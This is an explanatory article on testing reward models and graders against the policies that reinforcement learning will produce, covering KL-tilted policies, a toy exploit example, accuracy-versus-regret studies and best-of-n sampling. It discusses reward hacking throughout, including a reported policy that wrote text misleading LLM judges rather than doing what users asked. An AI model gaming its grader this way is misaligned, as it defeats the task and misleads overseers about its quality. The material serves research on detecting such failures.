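# Testing reward models and graders on the policy that training will produce

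## Why a grader that works today can fail on a later policy

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it in the later stages of building a language model, once the model can write fluent text. The scores stand in for what the developers want, such as helpful answers or working code. Developers usually check the grader on answers from the current model, but training then changes the answers the model gives. By the end of a run, the model may write things that rarely appeared in the check, and the grader's scores on those can be badly wrong.

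### Policies, graders and rewards

A *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The term comes from older work on games and robots, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains how it applies to language models. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and appending the token to the text gives the next state. The reward does not carry over. The rules of Go determine who wins, but text has no such rule, so developers have to build a reward from data.

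A *grader* is anything that scores outputs for training, such as a language model acting as judge, a suite of software tests, a person, or a *reward model*, a model trained on comparisons or ratings to predict how good an answer is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe for a reward model. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the model so that 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) is close to the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores.

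The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. The *gold reward* is a better measure of quality that researchers use to check the proxy, such as a careful human panel or a much stronger model. *Overoptimisation* is continuing to train after gains in the proxy reward have stopped raising the gold reward, and *reward hacking* is getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score answers highly when they contained an apology. This barely lowers the reward model's accuracy as long as few answers apologise, but training against the reward model pushes the policy towards apologising.

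### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

Developers rarely maximise the proxy reward on its own. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum would then be a model that produces only the single highest-scoring text, and that this would happen even with a perfect reward. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure, in units called nats, of how far one policy's output distribution has moved from another's. To compute it, take answers from the new policy π and average the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the answer. Training then maximises

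E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and β is a positive number, the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

The *tilted policy* is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one.

The proof is short enough to give. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from one rearrangement. Write π* for the tilted policy and Z for the sum that rescales it. Putting the definition of π* into KL(q ‖ π*) gives, for any policy q at all,

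E_q[r] − β·KL(q ‖ π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(q ‖ π*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β·log Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the objective is largest only when q equals π*. Physicists know the expression for π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

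A smaller β means stronger optimisation, because it makes the exponent r/β larger. If one answer scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25. Tilting also exponentiates errors in the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the effect of a systematic error in people's comparisons. If the reward model learns this error and the gap between its scores for two answers shifts by Δr, their relative odds change by a factor of exp(Δr/β).

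### Three answers, one of them an exploit

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The starting policy gives a good answer with probability 0.70, for which the proxy and gold rewards are both 1. It gives a bad answer with probability 0.2999, for which both rewards are 0. With probability 0.0001 it gives an exploit, a worthless answer with a gold reward of 0 that the grader scores as 4.

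This grader is very good by any ordinary standard. On the starting policy's answers, it misjudges one in 10,000, and its scores have a correlation of 0.996 with the gold reward. Someone who checks 1,000 sampled answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no example of the exploit.

Tilting the policy at β = 0.5 gives weights of 0.70 × e² = 5.172 for the good answer, 0.2999 × e⁰ = 0.2999 for the bad one and 0.0001 × e⁸ = 0.298 for the exploit. Dividing each weight by their total, 5.770, gives the new probabilities. The calculation is the same for the other values of β.

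| Policy | Good | Bad | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 29.99% | 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 86.2% | 13.6% | 0.25% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.5 | 89.6% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.25 | 4.1% | 0.03% | 95.8% | 3.88 | 0.04 | 8.7 |

The grader is identical in every row. At β = 1 and β = 0.5, training looks like a success, with gold reward well above where it began. At β = 0.25, about 96% of the answers are worthless. The change is sudden because the exploit scores three points higher than the good answer, so tilting multiplies its odds against the good answer by exp(3/β). That factor is 20 at β = 1, about 400 at β = 0.5 and about 163,000 at β = 0.25. The exploit starts at odds of 1 to 7,000, so the two become equally likely near β = 0.34.

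Gold reward peaks a little earlier, at about 0.91 near β = 0.58, when the exploit makes up roughly 2% of answers. The policy at β = 0.5 is therefore already slightly overoptimised, but someone watching only the proxy reward couldn't tell, because it keeps rising. Researchers have measured curves of this shape in real training.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a formal definition of reward hacking on this pattern. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and says hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never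 shows, and the exploit is behaviour of that kind. At β = 0.25, the correlation between the proxy and the gold (true) reward across the policy's answers has fallen from 0.996 to −0.99. The policy at β = 0.5 does not count as hacking under this definition, because its true reward of 0.90 is higher than the base policy's 0.70, even though the exploit is about 500 times as common as it was.

The general point does not depend on the toy numbers. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model may predict preferences well on the set of answers it was fitted to, but that this does not guarantee accuracy on the answers an optimised policy gives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the error "decision-dependent", because optimisation changes the answers and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. In *How Neural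 Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in a simplified mathematical setting without a language model. A small average error under the starting distribution does not by itself guarantee that the tilted policy will be good, and their bound on the damage from errors in the fitted reward grows as β shrinks.

A reasonable objection to the example is that the tilted policy is the optimum of the objective, and training may take a very long time to reach it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient (the family of algorithms that developers normally use) without a KL penalty. In their simplest case, an answer's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) grows at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward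 exceeds the average. That rate is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for the good answer above and 0.0001 × 3.3 = 0.00033 for the exploit, so the good answer's logit initially rises more than 600 times as fast.

Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the true reward disagree only on answers whose starting probability is below some threshold, then training on either one for a given time produces nearly the same policy. So a rare exploit may well be harmless in a short run. But this threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee soon stops applying. Their equations also include a term for similarity between answers, since raising the probability of one answer raises that of others with similar features. A stylistic exploit, like the apologies, can therefore spread faster than the rarity of any one form of it would suggest.

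### Which later policy?

The example already includes three later policies, one for each β, and the grader is safe for two of them and disastrous for the last. "The later policy" can mean at least four different things, and each needs a different kind of test.

A later policy can mean the policy after the next update. Training algorithms usually keep updates small. PPO, the algorithm behind many early systems, does this by limiting how far the ratio between new and old probabilities can move, as Liu and colleagues explain. When updates are small, the next policy's answers are almost the same as the current policy's, so fresh samples from the current policy, if judged correctly, are a reasonable test of the grader.

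The same samples also indicate which way the policy is about to move. Over a small step, the average of any feature of the answers, such as their length, changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward among answers to the same prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used this rule to forecast what would happen after a change of reward model. They were forecasting the policy's behaviour from the scores, and did not check the reward model's judgements answer by answer. For six edited reward models they ranked the edits by their expected effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over training steps 20 to 30 the forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed one. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. A team that had read the early result as a verdict on the whole run would have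 chosen among these edits almost exactly backwards. (When the researchers instead swapped in reward models trained on more data or built on a different base model, the order held to step 200, so the reversal is not inevitable.)

"Later" can also mean at a given distance from the current policy, say ten nats of KL divergence, however many steps that takes. No such policy exists yet, so the tester needs a stand-in. The tester can draw several answers and keep the one the grader scores highest, or give current samples importance weights, which count each answer according to how much more probable it would be under the later policy. The tilted policy is the natural target for both methods, since the identity above implies that no other policy at the same distance has a higher average proxy reward. But distance alone does not determine the policy, because a model can move just as many nats by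 changing its tone or language without exploiting the grader.

Most developers probably have in mind the policy at the end of the planned run. That policy depends on the algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, and the tilted formula can overstate how far it will move. Wang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting and trained for 400 steps at each of three values of β. The policy's early response was the same at all three values, and the response later levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. They tested one policy of 1.7 billion parameters in one set-up, so the factor of a half may not hold elsewhere.

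To test how a grader will work at the end of a run, it helps to have outputs from a model that has been through similar training: one from a cheaper trial run, one extrapolated from the changes so far, or a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model at one step of training. It also helps to repeat the test during training. When Wang and colleagues cut the reward for formatting and recomputed their covariance at a later checkpoint, the pressure on the policy had doubled at one value of β and changed sign at another.

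In the most demanding sense, a "later policy" is any policy that training could reach. Samples from a single distribution cannot show that a grader works for all of these policies, so testing requires a search for bad answers that score highly, using any method that finds them. This search can expose faults, but it cannot show that a useful grader is safe for every possible policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, giving everything the same score. A useful grader can at best be safe for a limited range of policies, so test results should be reported with that range.

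### New prompts and noisy scores

Two other problems look similar but need different treatment. One is that users' prompts change. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates prompt shift, where the prompts come from a new distribution, from response shift, where the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different or updated model. Both are kinds of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a grader was built or tested on and the data it is later used on. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested reward models under each kind, measuring their accuracy and whether their confidence matched it. The exploit in the example is purely response shift, because the prompt stays the same throughout. Collecting a thousand new prompts and having today's model answer them would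 be a sensible check for a change in users, but it could easily miss a fault of this kind.

The other kind of error is noise. A person who grades the same answer twice may give it a 6 and then a 7. If such errors are independent and average out to zero for every answer, they make training slower and less steady but don't change the expected reward or the optimal policy. The exploit's four points do change the expected reward, because they recur every time the answer does. Averaging ten scores of the same answer therefore reduces noise but doesn't remove those four points.

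A reward model is fitted to a finite set of human judgements, and any mistakes it learns from them stay in its scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how a shift in judgement that depends on the raters' own state passes from the comparisons into the fitted rewards, and then into the odds of the policy's answers.

### What every test needs

Testing a grader on a later policy requires outputs like those that policy will produce, along with correct judgements of them.

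The current samples have *coverage* if they include the kinds of output the later policy will produce. In the example, a tester who draws from the starting policy needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. Reweighting the sample does not help if the exploit is not in it.

The tester must also judge the samples correctly, and collecting more of them does not help with that. Suppose the tester finds the exploit and checks the grader's score of 4 against a second reward model trained on the same comparisons. If both models learned to reward apologies, their scores will agree and the grader will pass. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the gold reward is the average of two stronger reward models' scores. This is practical, but any error those two models share with the proxy would not show up in the results.

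Human judgement is also limited, because annotators often disagree. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from well-known projects, in which annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one and 72% in another, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. With that much disagreement, a fault in one answer out of 10,000 goes undetected, but the same fault appears in about one of every 19 answers from the policy at β = 0.5.

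## What accuracy on a fixed test set says about training

The usual way to check a reward model is to test it on pairs of answers that people or a trusted judge have already compared. Its *pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. A reward model with eight billion parameters completes the *RewardBench 2* test set in about eight minutes (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), whereas some of the training runs described below took around 120 hours. Developers would therefore like to use the test to predict the outcome of training, and several groups have measured how well this works.

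### Accuracy and regret

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy on a prompt x as the probability that the proxy reward difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′) has the same sign as the gold reward difference, for a pair of answers (y, y′) drawn from a distribution D.

The definition does not specify D, and accuracy can depend heavily on that choice. The grader in the three-answer example correctly ranks 99.97% of non-tied pairs when both answers come from the starting policy, but 0.03% when both come from the policy at β = 0.25. The definition also does not account for the size of a mistake, so scoring a worthless answer 0.01 points too high counts the same as scoring it four points too high if both errors put the pair in the wrong order.

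*Policy regret* is the gold reward that a developer gives up by training on the proxy instead of on the gold reward itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it at a fixed KL divergence from the starting policy. They take the gap in gold reward between the best policy within that distance and the policy that training produced, and divide it by the gap between the best and the worst. Nobody can find the best and worst policies for a real language model, so they estimate regret from two training runs with identical settings. One run uses the proxy and ends at π, the other uses the gold reward and ends at π*. With J for a policy's average gold reward, they compute

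[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

If training on the gold reward raises J from 0.5 to 0.9 and training on the proxy raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio is 0.5 because the proxy produced half the gain that the gold reward did. A ratio of 1 means no regret, and a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

### How well accuracy predicts regret

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers then optimised a Llama 3 policy using either *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest, or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

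Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with estimated regret under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, so under PPO it accounts for about 41% of the variation in estimated regret. Picking the most accurate reward model worked only moderately well. Under PPO, the policy trained on that model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, where always coming first would give 1 and always coming second would give 0.5. The setting also favors accuracy, because the proxies and the gold reward share a base model and differ mainly in random label errors. The correlation could well be lower with real human preferences as the gold reward.

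### Equal accuracy, different policies

In the simplest model of a faulty grader, accuracy would settle the matter. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with variances σ_r² and σ². An answer that scores one point above average on the proxy is then, on average, d points above average on the gold reward, where

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

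Accuracy a alone determines d. Wen and colleagues solve the relation numerically, but it simplifies to d = sin²(180° × (a − ½)). At 75% accuracy, d is one half, so half of any gain in proxy reward carries over to the gold reward. At 90% accuracy, about nine tenths does. The same share would carry over for any two graders with the same accuracy, and the gold reward would never fall, however hard the policy was optimised.

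The experimental results didn't fit this model. With one reward model as the gold standard, gold reward barely dropped as best-of-n chose from more answers. With another, it dropped for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar. The errors in the second case were probably not independent noise.

Two graders that each misjudge one pair in ten can affect training very differently, depending on where they make their errors. One may only mix up answers of nearly equal quality, which does little harm. The other may overrate one kind of answer, like the apologies described earlier, and training will then produce more of it. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a case like this for a reward model that scores robots from images, in which the evaluation masked errors on the subset of behaviour that optimisation later amplified. The robots' success rate rose while one kind of failure became more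 common, so even a check on overall success would have missed the problem.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models (language models that write out a judgement) with similar results on three public test sets. It used each one to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy under the same settings, and the reward climbed steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the other collapsed.

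### Which pairs to test on

Better-chosen test pairs can make accuracy more informative. Wen and colleagues tried several changes, and the results differed between best-of-n and PPO.

Matching the test prompts to the task improved the prediction under best-of-n. Accuracy on coding questions was the best predictor of regret on coding questions, with a correlation of 0.72, and accuracy on mathematics was the best predictor of regret on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.61. This pattern did not hold under PPO, where the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO. The prediction for PPO also weakened steadily as the share of reworded test prompts grew. The choice of test prompts mattered more in Shang and colleagues' policy gradient experiments. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set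 was a useful guide to which reward model would do better, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a negative correlation with the result.

The quality of the answers in a pair mattered too. The most predictive pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so by the end the policy mostly gives answers that would have ranked near the top of the original sample, and the grader's ability to separate poor answers from middling ones no longer matters much. Developers can adjust a test set for this in advance when the current policy already produces the better answers now and then, but not when it never gives them.

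Adding answers per prompt made accuracy a slightly better predictor of regret. Under PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and regret was 0.64 with two answers per prompt and 0.67 with five. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But people have to make more comparisons to rank five answers than two, and when the number of comparisons was held constant, the advantage under PPO mostly disappeared. Calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, barely predicted regret, with a correlation of 0.06.

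### Two benchmarks and the training runs behind them

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked it against human votes on trained models. One part contains 16,038 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The other part has 2,555 prompts from tests of mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

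Researchers used each of nine well-known reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models in Chatbot Arena. The reward models' accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor of these votes, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many metrics on the same nine models biases its correlation upward.

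A more accurate reward model sometimes produced a worse policy. Two reward models from the InternLM2 family had average accuracies of 63% and 60% on the right-or-wrong half of the benchmark. The policy trained with the 63% model scored 1173 on the Arena, slightly below the untrained Llama's 1178, while the policy trained with the 60% model scored 1204. RewardBench was a worse predictor of policy quality than this benchmark, since a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy among these strong reward models.

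The training method limits what this check can show about later policies. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Each reward model scored 16 answers per prompt from the starting model but none from the changed policy, so the policy could not drift towards the reward model's errors over many rounds. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may lead to more overoptimisation and may need different qualities in a reward model.

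Malik and colleagues ran PPO. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Most prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. In five of the six areas, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

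For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The answers came from a fairly weak model, because stronger ones got so many right that the choice hardly mattered. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results. For PPO, 17 reward models were used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

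| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three of the same kind, deliberately spoiled with flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

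Across all 17 runs, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the result after PPO. Without the three spoiled reward models, the correlation is −0.72. Over the same 14 reward models, the correlation with best-of-n results is still positive, at 0.65. So in this set of runs, the benchmark can be used to identify terrible reward models for PPO, but among the rest, a higher score tends to go with a worse result after PPO.

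Most of the reversal comes from the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-n results, but training with one of them left the policy's performance almost unchanged. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so the penalty is surprisingly large for such a small mismatch. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download that reward model. They found the same pattern with four other benchmark scores.

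The nine well-matched reward models all gave nearly the same result, although their benchmark scores ranged over almost 19 points. This offers only limited reassurance to anyone with a mediocre grader, because the researchers used a KL penalty and report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A reward model that would have ruined the policy later in training could still be among the nine.

Accuracy sometimes predicts the result of reinforcement learning well. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to predict a simulator's true reward from videos of a robot, and found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on held-out videos and the robot's performance after training. It measured accuracy by the average size of the error, which, unlike pairwise accuracy, reflects how far off each score is.

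### Why an accurate grader can train slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so accuracy predicts its results better than those of policy gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Policy gradient also uses the gaps between scores, since an answer's logit grows faster the further its reward is above the average. A reward model that gives three likely answers scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them correctly, but the policy will hardly change.

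The relevant quantity is *reward variance*, the variance of the grader's scores over the answers the policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, so comparing reward models fairly requires first putting their scores on the same scale.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time policy gradient takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. It holds for the gold reward as well as for the proxy. They also prove, for a simplified policy in which every answer has its own logit, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost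 every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only has to score a single good answer much higher than all the others.

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to give, so the best reward model can differ between starting policies. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several small language models, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the gold reward. No ranking that ignores the policy could have picked the best reward model for every language model they tested.

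The main experiment used a policy of 2.8 billion parameters and five reward models, each trained on a different mixture of data. Some of the training pairs were *on-policy*, meaning both answers came from the starting policy. The rest were *off-policy*, taken from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models.

| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
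|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model in the last column, which is the worst of the five on the policy's own answers. Reward models like it trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.111, and it raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did.

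Across these six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the data. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative figures are largely due to the artificial sixth model and shouldn't be taken as evidence that accuracy does harm. These results are also for short runs. In longer runs, gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, and Razin and colleagues expect accurate reward models to be less prone to this. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

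Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that drawing the test answers from the policy's own model did not consistently improve the prediction. The results probably differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Random label flips damage a reward model more or less everywhere, so almost any sample of answers will reveal the damage. Training on different kinds of answers puts the errors in different places, so the choice of test answers matters a great deal. Real reward models are probably closer to the second case. In both studies, though, the "on-policy" answers came from the policy before training, so even the better test covers only that policy.

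### A gold judge that failed as well

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared a fixed test with long training runs on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

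The fixed test measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained three policies, with four to eight billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
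| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, did not imitate the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |

The second and third judges differ by less than a tenth of a point on the fixed test but led to opposite outcomes. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, so its own judge gave it very high scores while its scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Gold-judge scores kept rising for policies trained with the 4B and 8B judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, and the sharpest gains came after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

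When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge was getting high scores by writing text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. It used the same approach in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge failed to detect the pattern even after they rewrote its instructions to target it. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

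These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this pattern, but the testing problem is more general. The small judge had learned to reason like the gold judge and seems to have picked up some of its blind spots, and the fixed test counted this resemblance as accuracy. The rising gold scores were also wrong, so in this case running the training to the end and checking with the gold judge would have missed the problem too, and it was found only by reading the outputs.

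### What to use a fixed test for

A fixed test is good for ruling out bad graders. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, the spoiled reward models scored low on the benchmark and gave poor results with both best-of-n and PPO, so a low score is reason enough to drop a grader before paying for a training run. A fixed test is also a reasonable way to choose a grader for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, it is not a reliable way to choose among the remaining graders unless they are closely matched to the policy, and in that case the choice may make little difference early in training.

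The test is more useful if its prompts come from the planned training set and its answers from the current policy, with extra weight on the best answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. The grader's worst category is worth checking as well as its average. Frick and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and human votes rose to 0.80 when they used scores near the bottom of each reward model's range across categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Measuring reward variance on the policy's own answers takes very little compute and gives some idea of how fast training will go.

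*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes testing a grader on a series of policies instead of pairs of answers. The method trains a first policy to imitate recordings of bad behaviour, and uses recordings of good behaviour to estimate how valuable each action is to an expert. It then improves the policy in small steps, each time shifting it towards the more valuable actions, so in theory every policy in the series is better than the one before. The grader scores behaviour from all of them, and its mark is the rank correlation between the order its scores give and the order of the series.

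In a simulated running task, this method scored the true reward at 0.99, a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal at 0.75, and one with a large bonus at 0.52. A method based on pairwise comparisons gave all three a perfect score. The results so far come from that task and a small grid world, not from language models. Wang, Ou and colleagues note that a high score is valid only for the range of behaviour the recordings cover. The series also goes from bad behaviour towards expert behaviour, so it may not include a policy that has learned to exploit the grader.

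## Best-of-n sampling as a preview of training

Best-of-n sampling tests a grader on answers selected by its own scores, whereas in a fixed test someone chooses the answers beforehand. The tester draws n answers to a prompt from the current policy, keeps the one with the highest proxy reward and measures its gold reward. Repeating this over many prompts with larger and larger n shows how quality changes as selection gets stronger. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training language models with human comparisons of summaries, describes the result of such sampling as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

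The average proxy reward cannot fall as n grows, because adding answers never lowers the grader's highest score. If the gold reward levels off or falls, that is a warning sign. Both rewards are for the same answers, so comparing them tests the grader itself.

### Running the test

One pool of answers is enough for every value of n. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew N = 256 answers to each prompt and sorted them by proxy reward. If someone picked n of the 256 at random, the answer in place i from the bottom would win with probability

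C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Answer i wins only if the other n−1 all come from the i−1 answers below it. With a pool of four and n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the pool's gold rewards with these weights gives the expected result for any n up to 256.

This method needs a gold reward for nearly every answer in the pool, which is practical only when the gold measure is another model. Human judges have fewer answers to judge if they see only the winners at a few values of n. The estimate is noisiest when n equals N, because it then depends on a single answer per prompt.

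### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Suppose that no two scores ever tie. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n−1 answers must all fall below u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so

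KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. The formula doesn't depend on the grader, so a tester can compare several graders at the same n and know that each has moved the policy equally far.

Many papers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The formula assumes there are no ties, and drawing the same answer twice counts as a tie, so it is nearly exact only when repeats are unlikely. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n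 increases. The formula is therefore reasonable for long free text but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

### The exploit under best-of-n

In the three-answer example, best-of-n returns the exploit unless all n draws miss it, so the probability is 1 − 0.9999^n.

| n | Exploit | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL by the formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
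| 16 | 0.16% | 1.00 | 0.998 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
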